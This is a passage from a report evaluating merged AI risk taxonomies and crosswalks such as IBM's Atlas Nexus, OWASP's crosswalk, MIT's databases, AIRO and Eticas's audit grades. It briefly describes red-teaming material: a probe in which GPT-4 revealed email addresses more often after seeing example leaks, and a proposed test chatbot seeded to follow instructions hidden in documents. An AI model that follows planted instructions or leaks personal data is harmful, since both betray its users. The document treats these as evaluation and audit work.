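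Company-run projects need a different safeguard, because IBM can shape the categories in its own Atlas without influencing a vote. Keeping other publishers' categories and their original definitions next to IBM's at least lets users see where IBM's view differs.

### When the maintainers leave

Under OWASP's rules, the board may retire an initiative if it becomes inactive or if its leader steps down and nobody takes over. This is better than letting a project lapse without notice. But people who have already downloaded a set of mappings may never hear that it has no maintainer, so the file itself should include the date of its last review.

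NIST's programme keeps mappings separate from the documents they link. Keller and colleagues note that people can then update a mapping without waiting for a new edition of either document. The programme also has a formal process for revising mappings when a document changes. A mapping still depends on its submitter's knowledge, but whoever takes over from the submitter can find it, see who made it and continue the work.

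One paid curator could probably handle the workload. If a shared ontology has 2,000 carefully checked mappings and a quarter of them need review each year, reviewing those 500 at 20 minutes each would take about 167 hours, or roughly a month of full-time work. At $100 an hour, this would cost about $16,700, less than half of what OWASP charges a large company for a year of Gold sponsorship. Settling disputes and adding new catalogues would cost extra. Getting one organisation to pay may be harder than doing the work, because the mappings mostly help other organisations' customers.

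AI agents could do part of the work. According to the summit's joint statement, one speaker, Collarana, argued that agents can make costly curation continuous. An agent could watch for new editions, compare definitions and list the mappings that need attention, but somebody would still have to approve the changes.

### Text that a project can't copy

ISO sells its standards and restricts republishing them, which is awkward for an ontology that relies on ISO's definitions, as AIRO does for 13 of its classes. Golpayegani and colleagues record the source of each definition in the file, and they reworded some to fit AI. A reader can trace a definition to the right clause but may have to buy the standard to see its context.

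Mappings avoid most of the problem because a mapping record needs only identifiers, a relation and a justification. A curator can cite a clause of an ISO standard and explain the choice of relation in their own words. But other people can't easily check the mapping. For example, a program that has to quote both definitions as evidence couldn't publish its quotations in full.

Open licences can conflict too. By default, OWASP publishes documents, spreadsheets and data files under CC BY-SA 4.0, which lets anyone reuse and change the material but requires adapted versions to carry the same licence. Nexus, which includes OWASP's list, is under Apache 2.0. Copying OWASP's ten entries unchanged and with credit should cause little trouble. But if a curator merged OWASP's and IBM's definitions into one, the new definition would probably have to carry OWASP's licence, unlike the rest of the project.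 Keeping each publisher's text in a separate entry, with a field for its licence, avoids this and preserves the original wording.

Projects also need to know that contributors had the right to give them the text. W3C and OASIS have contributors sign an agreement. OWASP's *Becoming a Project Contributor* requires no agreement and treats contributing as permission, on the understanding that the contributor owns the rights. This makes contributing easy, but a volunteer who pastes a paragraph from an ISO standard could cause a copyright problem that nobody notices for years.

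### Several "common" vocabularies

DPV, AIRO, the Nexus ontology and the CoSAI Risk Map all offer a shared way to describe AI risks. OWASP alone has two large AI security projects. The *AI Exchange* calls its guide "THE source on AI security" and says it shaped an ISO standard on the subject. The GenAI project publishes the better-known top-ten lists. OWASP's leaders were discussing the standing of both projects early last year, according to a thread on the foundation's mailing list, *Flagship status for two AI projects* (2025).

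Maintainers can fairly reply that these vocabularies borrow from each other. IBM based part of its schema on AIRO and DPV, and DPV took in AIRO and VAIR. The two OWASP projects also work differently. The Exchange relies on selected experts and a partnership with formal standards bodies, while the GenAI project lets any community member propose changes.

Borrowing terms doesn't keep vocabularies compatible, as IBM's shortened version of AIRO's risk class shows. Each project should publish mappings for its schema as well as its risk categories, so that software can check whether "risk" or "control" means the same thing in both. If DPV's group and IBM each named one person to maintain those mappings, a proposal for an escaped-agent entry could go to either project, and the other could link to the entry without approving the same definition.

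## What merged ontologies are used for and how well they work

Maintaining a merged ontology is worth the effort only if people assess AI systems better or faster with it than with the separate catalogues. IBM, OWASP and MIT have built working tools on linked catalogues, but none seems to have published a comparison. The results so far are mostly counts of visits and citations, checks of a language model's labels, and worked examples by the tools' own developers.

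### From a use case to a list of risks

AI Atlas Nexus takes a short description of a planned AI system and returns a list of risks. In the triage demonstration by Vejsbjerg and colleagues, a language model proposes the risks from one catalogue and the user reviews them. Once the user selects a risk such as Confabulation, Nexus looks up related risks, controls and benchmarks in its knowledge graph. The user can then download the results as a data file to share with colleagues or developers.

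The links between catalogues matter mainly for that lookup. A language model produces the initial list from a single catalogue, so a company could get much the same list without any mappings. If the model leaves Confabulation off that list, the user may never find the controls linked to it.

Vejsbjerg and colleagues report that the online demonstration has had over 5,700 visits and that early, informal feedback was positive. IBM has also tried the software in one of its main products and found strong customer interest. Visits and customer interest don't measure how often Nexus proposes the right risks, or whether its users do better than people who just read the catalogues. The paper is a three-page description of a demonstration and includes no controlled test.

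### From a vulnerability to controls

The crosswalk that OWASP released in September 2026 lets users look up controls for a known vulnerability. It covers 51 vulnerabilities and 25 frameworks, up from 41 and 20 in an earlier edition that Guilherme Junior describes in *GenAI Security Crosswalk*. When a company ticks the frameworks it already follows, a web page lists its gaps. A script can also produce a report on one framework, with notes on each control and an action plan.

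According to Guilherme Junior, every mapping file answers the question of which controls in a framework address a given vulnerability. That makes "addresses" the implied relation, but the links in the earlier edition mean several different things:

| OWASP entries | Linked to | What the link means |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the ten risks for agents | Article 14 of the EU AI Act, on human oversight | A legal duty is relevant to the risk |
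| Each of the ten risks for agents | Clause A.5.2 of ISO/IEC 42001, on impact assessment | An organisation should assess the risk |
| Data security risks | SC-28, a US government control for stored data | A safeguard reduces the risk |
| Data security risks | The data operations layer of MAESTRO, a threat model | The risk starts in this part of the system |
| Prompt injection | An attack suite called LAAF | A test can detect the risk |

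Guilherme Junior points out that the MAESTRO files record where a risk originates, not which control addresses it. An impact assessment may reveal that an agent could misuse its tools, but it doesn't prevent the misuse. Because all ten agent risks link to the same clause on impact assessment, that link can't help a company choose different safeguards for different risks.

A crosswalk can also describe how its entries relate. Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM)* (2026) gives a relation, a rationale and a strength for each link between its own controls and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. For example, it records NIST's Govern 1.0 as a subset of one control (strength 10) and as intersecting with another (strength 8), which shows that the second control matches only part of what NIST asks for.

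The OWASP crosswalk's coverage score needs similar care because it can also produce false coverage. In the earlier edition, a score based only on ticked boxes is rightly labelled "Self-Assessed". The top label, "Tool-Validated", requires evidence for at least 20 entries, so a company could earn it with no evidence for 21 of the 41 vulnerabilities.

A careful review of the whole crosswalk would take roughly 210 to 640 hours, at 10 to 30 minutes for each of the 1,275 combinations of 51 vulnerabilities and 25 frameworks. OWASP promises a public correction notice before it releases a fix that requires significant changes to a mapping file. This helps users who have copied a bad link, but only after somebody has found the mistake. An independent check of even 100 randomly chosen links would give users a rough error rate.

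### Classifying incidents and safeguards at MIT

MIT uses a shared taxonomy to organise reports of past AI incidents. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy* describes how a language model reads reports from the public AI Incident Database and rates each incident's severity, from negligible to catastrophic, for 13 types of harm. MIT's incident tracker also classifies incidents by the causes and domains in the MIT repository. The hospital could use the tracker to search for past cases of AI systems giving false information without guessing the original reports' wording.

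MIT reports that the model agrees with the experts' consensus about as well as two independent experts agree with each other. It gives no figure, and the article with the details is forthcoming. A model could meet this standard and still be worse than a single expert.

Suppose each incident needs a yes-or-no label, the consensus is always right, and each expert is independently right 80% of the time. Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong:

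0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68

A model that agreed with the consensus on 68% of incidents would do so as often as the experts agree with each other, but it would be wrong 32% of the time, compared with 20% for each expert. The real model may be much better than this, and the article should make that clear if it reports how often individual experts agree with the consensus.

The incident reports also limit what the tracker can show. People submit them voluntarily, so the database is a biased sample. The severity scale rates single incidents and leaves out harms that build up across many events, such as job losses. Counts for different harms overlap because one incident can cause several. MIT therefore tells users to treat trends in the data as indicative and to check them further.

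The companion database covers safeguards. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Risk Mitigations* describes 2,206 measures from 47 documents. The researchers found these documents by screening over 12,000 records and asking 104 experts for suggestions. Each measure has labels for the risk it addresses, who should carry it out and at what stage. A language model helped assign the labels, and the researchers checked its work against human reviewers. The hospital could therefore filter out measures that only a model's developer can take and see what it could do itself.

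MIT states that the database shows what documents propose, not what organisations use or what works. If thirty documents recommend human review and one recommends an automatic record checker, it doesn't follow that human review is better. The researchers also excluded documents about a single risk or a single type of AI system. This kept the collection general, but it would exclude a detailed guide to stopping prompt injection, for example.

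### What the tests of AIRO and VAIR measured

Developers often test an ontology with *competency questions*, questions that its users should be able to answer from data stored in it. Golpayegani and colleagues used four sets of them, about identifying high-risk systems under the EU AI Act, describing a system's intended purpose, documenting its risks, and registering it in the EU's database.

For example, the hospital might ask, "Which of the chatbot's risks have no control?" AIRO passes this test if somebody can write the question as a database query, which requires classes for risks and controls and a relation between them. This is a useful check on the schema. But if nobody at the hospital has thought of hidden instructions, even a correct query won't find them because they won't be in the database.

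The researchers also used two automated scanners. OOPS! looks for common mistakes in ontology design. Most of the warnings they left unresolved were about deliberate choices, such as not restricting what some relations can connect, and one was a false alarm. FOOPS! checks whether an ontology is findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable, and both AIRO and VAIR got full marks. These qualities are worthwhile, but the score doesn't measure how well an ontology describes AI risks.

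Two reasoners also found no contradictions in AIRO, but it doesn't declare some of its classes mutually exclusive, so there were fewer possible contradictions to find.

The three modelled cases were Uber's identity check, the Spanish police system VioGén, and Proctify, an invented exam monitor. Golpayegani and colleagues chose systems from different fields that were probably high-risk under the Act and, for the two real ones, had detailed documentation. They entered the information by hand. The cases show that AIRO can describe quite different systems and harms, but nobody had to find an unknown risk, because the harms at Uber and VioGén were already public and the researchers had designed Proctify to show what the ontologies could do.

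In the published extract of the Proctify model, the system's purpose, domain and level of automation include standard terms from VAIR, but the risk (inaccuracy for darker skin) and its control (bias testing) have names made up for the example. Another team entering the same kind of data could easily give the same risk a different name, and somebody would then have to map the two names to each other.

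### Who has used AIRO and VAIR

Golpayegani and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluation was limited and offer the ontologies' uptake as further evidence. By July 2026 they had analysed 63 works that cited the AIRO paper and 58 that cited the VAIR paper. They give the total as 121, but ten works cite both papers, so the total should be 111.

| | AIRO | VAIR |
|---|---|---|
| Citing works analysed | 63 | 58 |
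| Cited it as related work | 36 | 23 |
| Reused the ontology | 22 (35%) | 8 (14%) |
| Reused the legal analysis | 3 | 14 |

A work can appear in more than one row. "Reused" includes cases where people read the definitions and borrowed ideas without loading the file into software. The count excludes the first author's own papers but may include papers by the other developers.

IBM is the best-known user of AIRO. Others have used it for quality management in medical AI, for documenting bias and for assessing effects on fundamental rights. More works have reused the VAIR paper's legal analysis than VAIR itself. They especially reused the five concepts for deciding whether a system is high-risk. Many of these works came from one group at Nokia Bell Labs, which also checked the five concepts with practitioners and compliance experts, so at least the concepts have had some outside scrutiny.

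Reuse of AIRO is good evidence that people find it convenient, which matters for a shared vocabulary, but weak evidence that it helps anyone notice more risks. Some users also adopt only part of AIRO, as IBM did with the definition of a risk.

### The objection that catalogues stop before measurement

Galdon Clavell and colleagues argue that most risk taxonomies name and sort risks but don't show how to turn a name into a test, a measured value and a grade that an auditor can defend. Without those steps, they write, a taxonomy "functions as a glossary". On this view, merging ten catalogues could produce a larger glossary that still doesn't show auditors how to test, measure or grade the risks.

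Their alternative starts from a risk, in this case leaks of personal data. They choose one way it can happen, *disclosure*, in which a model reveals personal data that someone gave it earlier in the same context. The auditor then needs a *probe*, which is a procedure for provoking the failure, and a *metric*, here the share of trials in which the model reveals an e-mail address. Fixed thresholds convert that share into a severity from 0 to 5, and the worst severity determines a grade from A to E.

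They apply this to an early version of GPT-4, using three probes that differ in how many examples of such a leak the model sees first:

| Examples shown | Addresses revealed | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1 |
| 1 | 51% | 4 |
| 3 | 84% | 5 |

The result is an E, marked "systemic" because two of the three severities are at least 3. Galdon Clavell and colleagues make a good case against averaging. The mean rate of 45% would hide that the model resists a lazy attacker but fails against one who makes a small effort.

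This shows that someone can follow written rules to get from a named risk to a grade. It is much weaker evidence that the grades are reliable. The percentages are published results from DecodingTrust, a public benchmark, not from an audit of a client's system. Eticas describes the thresholds as a first attempt and has run the whole process only on selected risks in two of its five core areas, privacy and bias. It keeps most of its other thresholds private, so outsiders can't reproduce the grades that depend on them. The paper doesn't report whether two auditors would give the same system the same grade.

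The grade depends heavily on the choice of probes. An auditor who used only the first probe would have found a severity of 1 instead of 5. Eticas argues that audits with different tests remain comparable "at the conceptual level" if they use the same risk identifier. That is true in that both audits are about leaks of personal data, but a hospital choosing between two suppliers needs to know that both faced equally hard tests.

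The example also doesn't test the benefit of merging catalogues, because GPT-4 would have revealed 84% of the addresses whether or not Eticas had mapped the risk to NIST's list. The mappings may help the hospital find the result afterwards, but that needs a separate test.

The objection is fair for a plain list of risks but less so for some of the linked systems. Galdon Clavell and colleagues themselves note that AIR 2024 has a companion benchmark. Nexus links risks to benchmarks, and Guilherme Junior lists 25 sets of runnable tests for OWASP's entries. LatticeFlow AI's *OWASP LLM Top 10 Mapping*, a vendor's product, connects ten risks to 40 controls and to pass-or-fail evaluations. Some risks will never have such a test and would be left out of a catalogue limited to testable risks. For example, no chatbot response can show whether the company has a working complaints procedure.

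### A study that could measure usefulness

A better study would have teams assess the same AI systems with and without a merged ontology. Researchers could build two systems, such as the triage chatbot and a tool for sorting job applications, and plant flaws in both. The chatbot might follow instructions hidden in documents or mix up two patients' records.

Each team would assess one system with the ontology and the other with the original catalogues. The researchers would randomize the order and which system is assessed with which method. Comparing each team with itself reduces the effect of differences in skill. Both conditions should include the same language model, because otherwise improvements due to the model could be attributed to the ontology.

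The teams would first list the system's risks, then answer a buyer's 20 questions from a file of tests and controls. The file might be organised by the IBM Atlas and the questions written in NIST's terms. The file should contain no relevant evidence for five of the questions, so the correct answer to those would be that there is none. This would catch a team that follows a loose link between the two taxonomies and offers a limit on user requests as evidence about copyright.

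| Outcome | How to score it |
|---|---|
| Missed risks | Share of a reference list that the team did not report |
| False coverage | Share of the five unanswerable questions for which the team offered evidence |
| Time | Hours to finish, with time for learning the tool recorded separately |
| Agreement | Risks that two teams both reported, divided by all the risks that either reported |

The reference list is the hardest part because no official list of a chatbot's risks exists. Cloud Security Alliance's *Validating LLM-Generated Control Mappings Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* notes a similar lack of ground truth for checking a language model's mappings between control frameworks. The researchers could start with the planted flaws and add any other risk that a team reported and independent experts confirmed. The experts shouldn't know which teams used the ontology.

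Agreement between teams needs to be read together with the share of risks they miss. Suppose the list has 20 risks. Without the ontology, one team finds 14 and another finds 12, with nine in common. They agree on nine of the 17 distinct risks they found, or 0.53, and miss an average of 35% of the list. With the ontology, both teams accept the same 12 suggestions. Their agreement rises to 1, but each team misses 40% of the list, and together they find 12 risks instead of 17.

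The number of teams depends on how large an effect the researchers want to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, the approximate number is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (σ / δ)²

Here δ is the average improvement and σ is the standard deviation of the improvement across teams. If the ontology reduces missed risks by 10 percentage points and σ is 20 points, the study needs about 32 teams. With two people per team and one day per system, the study takes 128 person-days of work, or about $100,000 at $100 an hour.

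The tasks also have to be hard enough to leave room for improvement. When La Malfa and colleagues compared three taxonomies, workers could classify at least 96% of the scenarios with each one. A shorter first study could use only the buyer's questions. It would take perhaps an hour or two per team and would test whether people can find evidence filed under another catalogue's name.
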